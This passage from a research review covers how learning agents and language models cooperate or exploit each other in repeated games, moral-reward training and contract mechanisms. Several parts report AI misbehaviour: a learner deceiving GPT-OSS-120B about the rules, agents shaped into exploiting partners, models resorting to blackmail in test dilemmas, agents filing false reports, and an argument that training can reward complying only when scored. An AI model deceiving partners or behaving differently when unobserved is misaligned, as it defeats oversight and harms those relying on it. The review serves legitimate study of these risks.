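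In Trust-and-Split, opponent shaping averaged 41.6 over eight runs. Two of them ended in greedy play, which earns about 27.5, so the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The main weakness of opponent shaping here is therefore that training sometimes fails. A developer can detect a failed run before release by testing the agent against a copy of itself.

Opponent-shaped agents would also do fairly well under selection. Suppose they make up a fraction *x* of a population, the rest are greedy, and agents meet at random. The opponent-shaped agents earn 41.6*x* + 26.2(1 − *x*) on average and the greedy ones 30.0*x* + 27.5(1 − *x*), so the opponent-shaped agents' share grows once it exceeds about 10 per cent. Summed-reward agents would lose share to greedy ones whatever fraction they started from.

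The shaped agents mildly exploit cooperative partners, however. When they met summed-reward agents, they earned 44.9 and their partners earned 37.1. In the silent bargaining game, they earned 134 and an unconditional cooperator earned 103. This exploitation helps stability because unconditional cooperators, which can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players, would earn less than the shaped agents in a population of them. The gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, so this conclusion is tentative.

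The learned best response to GPT-OSS-120B, described earlier, tricked that model by misstating the rules. A learner trained against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano did the same after about 150 training steps, though the researchers could afford only one run. Both exploited models used little reasoning, and in the example from GPT-OSS-120B, that reasoning covered arithmetic but not whether the partner was lying. When Piche and colleagues froze an opponent-shaped agent and trained a new learner against it, the learner found no way to exploit it and ended up cooperating, which earns the highest reward against a partner that retaliates and then forgives.

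The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, with three runs each, to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the average points per round when an agent plays another agent of the same type.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Silent bargaining | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No games against earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between identical deals | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
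| No opponent-shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Constant defection earns 1 point in this prisoner's dilemma, 82.5 in silent bargaining and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split. Without the opponent-shaping term, training therefore led to greedy play in all three games. The other two parts each made a large difference in only one game. Training against earlier versions of the agent varied its partners, and using identical deals reduced noise from luck in the game with private hands.

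### How far the result can be trusted

The weight on the opponent-shaping term, β, must be chosen carefully. If β is too small, agents become greedy. If it is too large, they can raise their credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues used a different value in each game. The settings that worked for Qwen in Trust-and-Split failed for Olmo 3.

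The language-model experiments also involved only two agents at a time, and training needed the partner's advantages, which a competitor is unlikely to supply.

Independent evidence for Advantage Alignment is weak so far. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports six failed attempts to reproduce Duque and colleagues' result in the prisoner's dilemma. Lee, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the experiment because its code was not public, so they may have missed an important detail. They reproduced the main result of *LOQA* in one of three runs with the published settings and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Piche and colleagues got Advantage Alignment to work in much larger models, but several of them had helped invent it. They have released their code, which should make independent testing easier.

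### Cooperation from varied partners

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without changing how training assigns credit, by adding training partners with fixed, randomly chosen strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They reproduced the process in stages to explain why this led to cooperation.

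The researchers first trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply without any change to its weights. This is called in-context adaptation.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned extortion, which means rewarding the partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. For example, an extortioner might cooperate in two of every three rounds as long as its partner always cooperates, and otherwise defect. With the standard payoffs, the partner averages 1.33 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so an adaptive partner cooperates and the extortioner averages 2.33. In the experiment, the newcomer earned about 1.9 or 2.25 points a round, depending on the learning algorithm. An agent that adapts to its partner can therefore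 be easier to exploit than one that always defects.

Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. Each punished defection and rewarded cooperation to some extent, which gave the other a reason to cooperate more. Both became more cooperative within each game, and training reinforced this change across games. In mixed training, the random strategies keep the agents adaptive, which makes extortion worthwhile, and mutual extortion then leads to cooperation.

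The same account explains why agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against other learners or knew from the start what kind of partner they had. These agents never needed to infer anything from their partner's moves, so each agent's moves had less influence on its partner's later moves, and cooperating gained it little.

The evidence comes from small recurrent networks in a single two-player game. The full mixed training led to cooperation with both algorithms, but with one of them, pairs of extortioners sometimes fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues tested an explanation proposed by the inventors of COALA-PG, an earlier method. Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce a mixed-training result from COALA-PG, which has no public code.

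Weis and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for language models, which already adapt in context. But Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy when trained on individual reward, so adaptability alone is not enough. Adding earlier versions of the same agent as partners did not prevent this. Those partners may have been too similar to one another, whereas random strategies include some that reward cooperation and others that never do. Training language models on individual reward against such a mixture would be an informative next experiment and would need few resources.

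### Shaping a partner into losing

An agent can also use opponent shaping to exploit its partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a method they call ShapeLLM to train one copy of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to influence another copy that was learning naively. The two agents played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five and tried to maximise its total reward across them. The shaper had no access to its partner's weights, but its prompt contained a running count of past outcomes, which let it track how its partner's behaviour was changing.

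In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, two naive learners earned 1 each. The shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10, so the partner nearly always cooperated while the shaper nearly always defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. It did about as well against partners that initially cooperated 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Giving a naive learner a similar count of the current episode's outcomes had no such effect, so the extra information alone does not explain the result.

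The exploited agent could have earned ten times as much by always defecting. Its owner would have a strong reason to replace it or retrain it against other partners, so exploitation this extreme might not last where owners can see what their agents earn.

The same method can help both agents if the shaper gains from helping. In a stag hunt, pairs of naive learners earned 1.30 each, mostly because both hunted hare. Pairs with a shaper earned 3.96 each out of a possible 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation by raising the shaper's reward for it from 3 to 6. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs, but this led it to cooperate while its partner defected, a known problem with summed reward.

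Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, trains an agent that exploits naive learners but cooperates with copies of itself. A small neural network learns how to revise the agent's strategy after each match, using only the moves it has seen and its own payoffs. During its initial training, 40 per cent of its matches were against copies of itself, 40 per cent against naive learners, and the rest against agents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. By the end of a series of matches, a naive partner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16 per cent. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other almost all the time.

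The next table puts three of these methods on the scale where 0 is the payoff from mutual defection and 1 is the payoff from mutual cooperation. The games and training lengths differ, so only large gaps between the scores mean much.

| Method | Shaper's score | Naive partner's score | Score of two shapers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| ShapeLLM | 1.48 | −0.45 | Not tested |
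| DUOS | 1.48 | −0.05 | 0.97 |

A naive learner gained from playing against LOLA, which looks only one learning step ahead. The naive learner lost to the methods that plan over a long series of updates, because they can first train it to cooperate and then exploit it.

Whether shapers cooperate with each other seems to depend on their training partners. Lee and colleagues paired two older methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners. The two agents earned 1.42 and 1.35 points a round in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. When M-FOS instead trained partly against another M-FOS learner, the two earned 2.99 each. An agent trained only against naive learners may therefore learn to exploit them but fail to cooperate with other shapers.

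Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that any agent that keeps training on its interactions with others can be manipulated this way, even by strangers who know nothing about its weights. Freezing the weights would stop a partner from shaping the agent's training, but not from extorting it within a game. In Weis and colleagues' work, the newcomer learned to extort an adaptive agent whose weights were frozen.

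## Training experiments: moral rewards and moral examples

Tit-for-tat works in repeated games where it is clear what counts as cooperating. An agent that deals with strangers in many kinds of situations might do better with a value, such as not betraying those who have kept their side of a bargain, because it could apply the value where nobody had worked out a strategy. Researchers have tried to train values into language models using moral rewards, worked examples and rewards for moral reasoning.

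### Rewards for keeping a norm

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0. They compared four rewards:

| Reward | Formula for each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 |
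| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Combined | Own payoff, minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated |

Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism by its total consequences. The utilitarian reward is therefore the same as summed reward and leaves agents just as open to exploitation. The combined reward in effect encourages tit-for-tat. Defecting always gains the agent 1 point in the current round, so a penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator, while defection remains the better reply to a defector. The purely deontological reward doesn't favor either reply to a defector.

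Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes against either tit-for-tat or a second learning model. The prompt asked for the action that would earn the most points. Despite this instruction, agents with the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate against tit-for-tat, and those with the deontological reward almost never defected on a cooperator. Selfish agents learned to defect, probably because training credited each move only with its immediate payoff. They earned about 1 point a round, while steady cooperation would have earned 3. When Tennant and colleagues replaced the selfish reward with a moral one halfway through training, the agents partly unlearned their defection. In later tests, they played much like agents trained only with the moral reward.

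The researchers then tested the agents in four other two-player games, including the stag hunt, with new labels for the actions. The deontological agents still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian agents had learned to cooperate whatever the payoffs were, rather than to work out what would do the most good. They cooperated even in a game where the highest total payoff required defection.

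The labels may also have made the agents look more cooperative in the tests. Cooperation was "action1" in training and "action3" in the tests, while defection was "action2" and then "action4", so an agent that always picked the lower number would have looked like a consistent cooperator. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the agents' behaviour changed, which suggests that part of what they had learned was tied to the labels themselves.

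A developer can apply the deontological reward knowing only the partner's last move, but needs the partner's payoff to apply the utilitarian one.

### Examples computed from a moral formula

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on worked examples instead of rewards. They computed the best choices under two formulas:

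self-interested value = expected own payoff

moral value = (1 − κ) × expected own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy

The last term is a version of Kant's test, in which one considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the standard prisoner's dilemma used above, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 if its partner's behaviour stays the same, and raises it by 1 if the partner switches too. The moral value is therefore higher for cooperation when κ exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as for a weight on the partner's payoff. Lu and colleagues set κ at exactly 0.5, so the choice depended on each game's payoffs.

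Each formula supplied 400 examples, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Each example contained the payoffs, the reasoning and the best choice. The researchers then tested the agents on six versions of this game, six of a trust game and six of an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide points and the other accepts or rejects the proposal.

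| | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Returns money in trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% | 33% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% | 95% |
| Trained on self-interest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Trained on the moral formula | 98% | 89% | 6% | 88% |

Before training, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, but the moral agent's choices depended more on them. When the first mover had cooperated, the moral agent's cooperation rate fell to 32 per cent in the version where a lone defector got 90 points, a lone cooperator 10 and two cooperators 45 each. This follows from the formula, because if every agent cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50 points over the two roles, which is more than 45.

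The agents followed their formulas less closely in the games they had not trained on. The self-interested agent returned money in more than half the trust games, though keeping it always paid more. In the ultimatum game, both agents rejected about half of the unequal offers, although neither formula favors doing so. Rejecting an offer left them with 10 points instead of between 15 and 40.

Lu and colleagues also had the agents set prices in a market with two sellers. When the instructions encouraged high prices, the moral agent charged less than the self-interested one, and untrained GPT-4o charged the most. When the instructions stressed competition, the moral agent charged less than the competitive price. The lower prices were good for buyers, but a seller that asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should favour the monopoly price, because the formula ignores buyers'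 losses. The training seems to have made the model behave more as people expect a moral agent to behave, without teaching it to apply the formula to a new problem.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) doubted that transfer between such similar games shows that a model has learned a principle. They trained Qwen3-4B on written dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. In separate runs, they trained it towards utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and virtue ethics (judging an action by what it shows about a person's character). Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled beforehand which action each theory recommends.

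The model got 3 points for choosing the recommended action, −1 for choosing the other and −3 for an unclear answer. It also got 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was on a list for the theory, up to a total of 2. A wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point and a right choice at least 3, so using utilitarian vocabulary could not make up for a non-utilitarian choice. But the reward did not measure whether the reasoning led to the choice.

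An and Du trained the model on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagree and tested it on 50 others. They scored how well the model's choices fitted each theory relative to the other two, so the three scores add up to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and was highest at the end of training. The deontological score rose from 0.21 to 0.66 halfway through and then fell. Virtue training never raised the virtue score above its starting value of 0.59. The researchers picked the best point in each run by its score on the test dilemmas, which overstates the deontological result in particular. The training and test dilemmas came from the same collection, and none involved a partner who could take advantage of the model's principles.

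### When the moral choice earns less

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested, without fine-tuning, how far nine models' existing values held when the moral choice earned less. The researchers presented the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game both neutrally and as stories about honouring a contract, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution. Partners who took advantage were common, since in the main experiments the partner either always cooperated or always defected.

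Every model cooperated more in the moral stories, but none did so consistently. GPT-4o-mini's moral choices rose from 33 to 76 per cent, while Qwen-3-235B's rose only from 0 to 8 per cent. The models' payoff scores fell by almost as much as their moral scores rose. This is largely because of how the payoff score is calculated: it compares each move with the alternatives in the same round, and the moral move always earned less. The models' partners also never changed their behaviour, so cooperating could not lead to higher payoffs later.

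Some runs ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold. All nine models behaved less morally under this threat. Even so, in rounds when survival was at stake, GPT-4o stayed above the threshold every time in the neutral version but only 54 per cent of the time in the moral stories. Qwen-3-235B always stayed above it.

Most models behaved best in the contract story, where only a business partner stood to lose, and worst in the privacy story, where the harm fell on users outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest the models cooperated more with partners than with competitors. Values of this kind may therefore protect outsiders least, and most of the other mechanisms also leave outsiders unprotected.

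### A norm held always, or only when someone is scoring

In all these experiments, somebody recorded what the agents did. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that this limits what any such training can establish. They compare two agents that are supposed to keep messages private. One always does. The other does so whenever its behaviour is scored, and otherwise discloses messages if that helps with its task. Behaviour counts as scored if the record of it feeds back into training, a test result or a decision about release. The argument has three premises:

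1. Training shapes an agent's norms only through the behaviour it scores.
2. Deployed agents do some of their work unscored.
3. An agent can tell better than chance whether its behaviour is being scored.

The central result follows from the first premise and fits on one line:

same behaviour in every scored episode → same reward → same training updates

The agent that always complies and the one that complies conditionally differ only where training has no data, so more data of the same kind cannot favour the first. The other two premises make this a practical risk. Disguising tests as ordinary use does not remove the problem, because the tests are still scored. Failing a test shows that an agent's compliance is conditional, but an agent may pass simply because it recognised the test.

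The result does not prove that training produces conditional agents, or even that it makes them likely. If both agents earn the same reward, inductive bias determines which one training produces. This is the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one of the many rules that fit the same data. Baum and colleagues see reasons to expect either outcome. Always complying is the simpler rule, since it requires no judgement about who is watching. But pretrained models can already tell contexts apart, so they may learn a conditional rule easily.

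A follow-up, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026), argues that ordinary training favors agents that comply only when a violation would be caught over agents that always comply, because it also rewards finishing the task. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each of ten tasks, and it can complete one of them only through a violation that the scorer misses. An agent that always complies earns 9 points, while the conditional agent earns 10. The size of this advantage depends on how often such tasks occur and how heavily training rewards success. Developers can reduce it by also rewarding agents that stop and hand the decision back.

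The follow-up adds that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains, so a large enough gain outweighs it even when the violation is observed. If Tennant and colleagues' agents had learned that betraying a cooperator carries a penalty of exactly 3 points, they would do it in any game where it gained them more than 3. Baum and colleagues accept that something closer to a firm constraint might form inside a network, though the reward does not select for it. They also exempt supervised training on examples, like that of Lu and colleagues, from this part of the argument, because it attaches no penalty to violations. Such examples still contain no information about conduct that goes unnoticed.

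For norms that no gain should outweigh, they recommend external constraints that make violations impossible. Some coordination mechanisms already work this way. For example, a buyer whose payment is in escrow cannot withhold it after delivery, whatever its values.

### How far trained values carry

Since the reward leaves some behaviour open, whatever else shapes that behaviour matters. In one small example, the reward for Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents did not depend on how they treated defectors. The agents learned to cooperate in general during training, but in later tests against a partner that moved at random, they mostly defected after the partner defected.

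Developers can influence which values a model learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had trained on first.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to unfamiliar situations. It started with fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. According to Anthropic's summary, training on very similar dilemmas made blackmail much rarer but did not improve the model's score on a separate, automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for its models and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably did improve its behaviour,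 although these texts were nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and teaching the model to explain the reasons for its actions worked better.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AI made it behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. Scores on more realistic tests were not substantially different after training on documents about well-behaved AI.

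Bad values can carry over too. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned agents on unrelated harmful material, and the agents then filed false reports against their competitors.

These results don't refute Baum and colleagues, because every test was scored, but they do bear on how worried to be. A value that carries over from stories to unfamiliar tasks is more likely to last without supervision than one that appears only in situations resembling its training. On present evidence, explanations and varied training material make this more likely than rewards in a single game do, though further training can still erase the effect.

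### The adoption problem

Even if an agent's trained kindness lasts, its developer may lose customers to one that does not train for kindness, because the kind agent's owner bears the losses while other people's agents benefit.

As the earlier examples of selection showed, defectors displace unconditional cooperators, but tit-for-tat players, once common enough, can outgrow defectors in a repeated game. A developer who wants a value to spread should therefore prefer "do not betray those who cooperate" to "always help".

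When agents meet only once, retaliation is no use, so they have to recognise each other in advance. Baum and colleagues cite the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that a disposition to keep agreements benefits those who have it, provided that others can detect it better than chance and that they exclude cheats from future dealings.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, better than chance is not quite enough. Suppose principled agents cooperate only with partners they judge to be principled, everyone else always defects, and each judgement is correct with probability *a*. Principled agents earn more than defectors only if their share of the population exceeds

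(1 − *a*) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

The threshold is one eighth if the judgements are 90 per cent accurate and one half if they are 75 per cent accurate. If accuracy is two thirds or lower, principled agents never do better, however many there are.

Baum and colleagues doubt that trained agents meet either of Gauthier's conditions, because tests cannot fully reveal an agent's disposition and exclusion is a weak penalty for a model that its developer can retrain or replace. The second objection is weaker in a market, because exclusion still hurts the model's owner, who decides which model to use. If nobody will trade with an agent, its owner has a reason to choose a more trustworthy one, unless the owner can relaunch the old agent under a new name.

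None of the training experiments in this section let users switch to agents with higher payoffs, so they do not measure how large a disadvantage morally trained agents would face. Baum and colleagues expect companies under competitive pressure to first cut voluntary safeguards that reduce performance, and conclude that regulators should require protection for the most important norms.

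## Direct comparison: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Most of the experiments above test one mechanism at a time, each with its own models and games, so their results can't be used to rank the mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms with the same models and games. Contracts scored highest, followed by mediators, then repetition, with reputation well behind.

### The set-up

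*CoopEval* has six model configurations play the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. The configurations are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model. Developers have since replaced most of these with stronger models. The prompt leaves out the game's name, labels the moves A0, A1 and so on, and tells each model to maximise its own points. Each model answers with a probability for each move.

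Under repetition, the same partners play 15 rounds and see the last three rounds of play. Tewolde and colleagues weight each round's payoff by the chance of reaching that round, assuming each round has a 0.8 probability of leading to another. Under reputation, each agent meets a random new partner every round. It sees the partner's recent record and, in a fuller version, also the records of the partner's past partners and of their partners.

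For the other two mechanisms, mediators and contracts, the players write the rules themselves. A mediator plays on behalf of those who delegate to it, following a short list that gives its move for each possible number of delegators. A contract sets an amount for each move, which the player making that move either collects from the others or pays to them, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Each player proposes one mediator or contract, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.

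Every possible line-up of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

### Scores by game

The table gives average welfare scores, from 0 if all defect to 1 if all cooperate. The last column gives the average over the four games after selection.

| Mechanism | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
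| **None** | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| **Reputation, simple record** | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Contracts outscore mediators almost entirely because of the public goods game. Without it, contracts average 0.78 and mediators 0.77. Repetition does better than either in the trust game and nearly as well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it scores much lower in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defect in the first round. Group size probably also lowers repetition's score in the public goods game, because a random trio drawn from the six configurations is less likely than a random pair to exclude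 the two weakest, GPT-4o and Qwen (30 per cent against 44 per cent).

The ranking of mechanisms changes completely in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Out of a possible 5 points, agents averaged 3.67 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. An agent in a stag hunt only needs to know whether its partner will also hunt the stag, and it can judge that from a record of past hunts. Contracts helped GPT-4o little and Qwen not at all, and each earned about 3.5 points. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models, and that this could matter more in more complex games.

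### How much the bare payoffs matter

With no mechanism, models without reasoning defected as readily as reasoning models. This complicates the claim by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that reasoning makes models free-ride. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, reasoning or not, on text from reasoning models.

The way an experiment presents the game also affects how often models cooperate. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 high-stakes stories with the structure of well-known games. In one, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the 490 stories built on the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 59 per cent, though both had almost always defected in *CoopEval*. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models they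 tested defected 91 per cent of the time on average.

The near-zero baseline in *CoopEval* comes from models that are given only a table of points and an instruction to maximise them. This setup is a demanding test of a mechanism because cooperation has to come from the incentives. The same mechanism would have less room to increase cooperation in a setting that already produces some.

### Why reputation did so badly

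Reputation should work for much the same reason as repetition, since an agent that defects today will later meet partners who know about it. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which leaves an agent with little reason to maintain a good record.

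Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' written reasoning. Under reputation, 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism, and very few mentioned returning a favour. A few defectors can also do more damage when partners rotate, because they disrupt dealings between other agents. When a victim retaliates, the agents it meets later have to judge whether the retaliation was justified.

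In theory the fuller record should help with that judgement. It lowered the score instead, and Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information does more harm than good. They also report that reputation works better with a shorter history and, oddly, with a lower chance of further rounds, which ought to make cooperation less attractive. These are their results for the prisoner's dilemma, on the same 0-to-1 scale:

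| Rounds visible | Chance of another round | Repetition | Simple record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The results are weaker than the conclusion suggests. Two visible rounds did better than three, but four did no worse than three, and the fuller record scored higher in two of the five settings. The main evidence against the fuller record is the trust game, where it lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.43.

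Public gossip may suit language models better than the form of reputation tested in *CoopEval*. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip among self-interested language-model agents in a donation game, in which one agent pays to give another a larger benefit and the recipient can never repay it. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the study shows that gossip can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the others' messages before acting. Gossip can tell an agent whether another behaved well, whereas an agent in *CoopEval* has to judge this from a nested log of moves and payoffs, and two agents reading similar logs may disagree. *The Reciprocity Gradient* also cites theoretical work by Hilbe and colleagues, in which some of the best-known reputation rules become unstable once agents hold different information. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a version that tells agents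 which conduct counts as good, so their low score for reputation does not show how well it would work with an explicit norm.

### Longer histories

In the table above, the number of visible rounds barely affected the results for repetition, but it ranged only from two to four. *The Memory Curse* extended the range to 80, in games of up to 500 rounds between copies of the same model. As more rounds became visible, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 per cent when it could see 80.

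The likely cause is that a single stray defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds. To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, the researchers replaced the true history with an equally long invented one full of cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-run consequences, all taken from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, three of which were absent from its training.

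The three-round window in *CoopEval* may therefore have made repetition look more effective than it is. An operator that wants to rely on repeated dealings should be cautious about giving agents their complete transaction history.

### Who can write a good contract

Most models can design a sound agreement for a simple game. Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each proposal would make cooperation stable. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games, largely because of poor proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2. A mediator can fail, for example, by cooperating no matter how many agents delegate, because an agent can then stay out and exploit those who delegated.

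The proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did, in 94 per cent of cases for the public goods game and 81 per cent for the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, which was harder, Claude's contracts succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the other models' contracts between 50 and 67 per cent.

Voting compensates for many bad proposals because the players need only one sound proposal to choose. If each proposal independently has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, two players produce at least one sound proposal 96 per cent of the time. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all the players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates.

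GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator had won. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to remain unpredictable. These failures to delegate probably explain the gap between mediators and contracts in the public goods game. A mediator that cooperates only when all three agents delegate is useless if one stays out, whereas once all three have signed a good contract, each does best to contribute even if another behaves erratically.

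Contracts carry a risk because they move points between players. In the public goods game with contracts, the group's average of 1.44 points out of a possible 1.5 hid an uneven split. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have had under full cooperation. Claude's results varied so much between the three repeats that one bad repeat could account for its loss. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that mostly disappears once occasional defectors become rare.

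### What selection adds

The differences between repetition, mediators and contracts disappear after 1,000 steps of selection. Models that cooperate reliably earn more from one another, users move to them, and the erratic models lose their share. Without a mechanism, selection works the other way and removes what little cooperation GPT-4o had contributed. (There is no selection score for reputation, because rotating partners leave no table of pairings to calculate it from.)

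The initial ranking thus mostly reflects how well each mechanism works with weak agents. GPT-4o scored 0.50 under repetition, 0.45 under contracts and only 0.24 under mediators. Contracts have an advantage on platforms where weak agents stay in use, but repetition does about as well where users quickly drop agents that earn little, and it needs neither an enforcer nor a trusted third party.

None of the six configurations was trained against the mechanisms, so none could learn, for example, to propose contracts that look fair but favour the proposer. Tewolde and colleagues leave fine-tuned and purpose-built agents to future work. Piche and colleagues' small model learned to talk GPT-OSS-120B into bad deals, which is a reason to expect that fine-tuned or purpose-built agents would find weaknesses that selection among existing models does not reveal.

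### Contracts without an enforcer

In *CoopEval*, a program makes every payment in a signed contract, and a mediator always does what it announced. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed this automatic enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, so either side can break the contract. Their agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several weeks in which prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing.

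Language-model agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, and still broke them when the terms were easy to meet. Telling the agents not to break contracts, or describing institutional incentives against it, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents then earned considerably less. Signing a contract therefore does little by itself to make a language model keep it, and the high score for contracts in *CoopEval* reflects contracts combined with enforcement.

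The agents also wrote worse contracts as the world became less predictable. In one setting with high uncertainty, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides, and a simple program that conceded a little each round did better. Unless prompted, the agents left out clauses covering what to do if something went wrong. *CoopEval* doesn't test how well agents write contracts for unpredictable conditions, because its contracts only have to cover two to four possible moves.

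*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also used enforcement, but in a richer game. Two players cross a four-by-four board, paying for each square with a chip of its colour. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need to trade. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every leftover chip is worth 5. The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but these promises are binding only if they have signed a contract. The researchers tested contracts that a program enforces and plain-language contracts that another model interprets.

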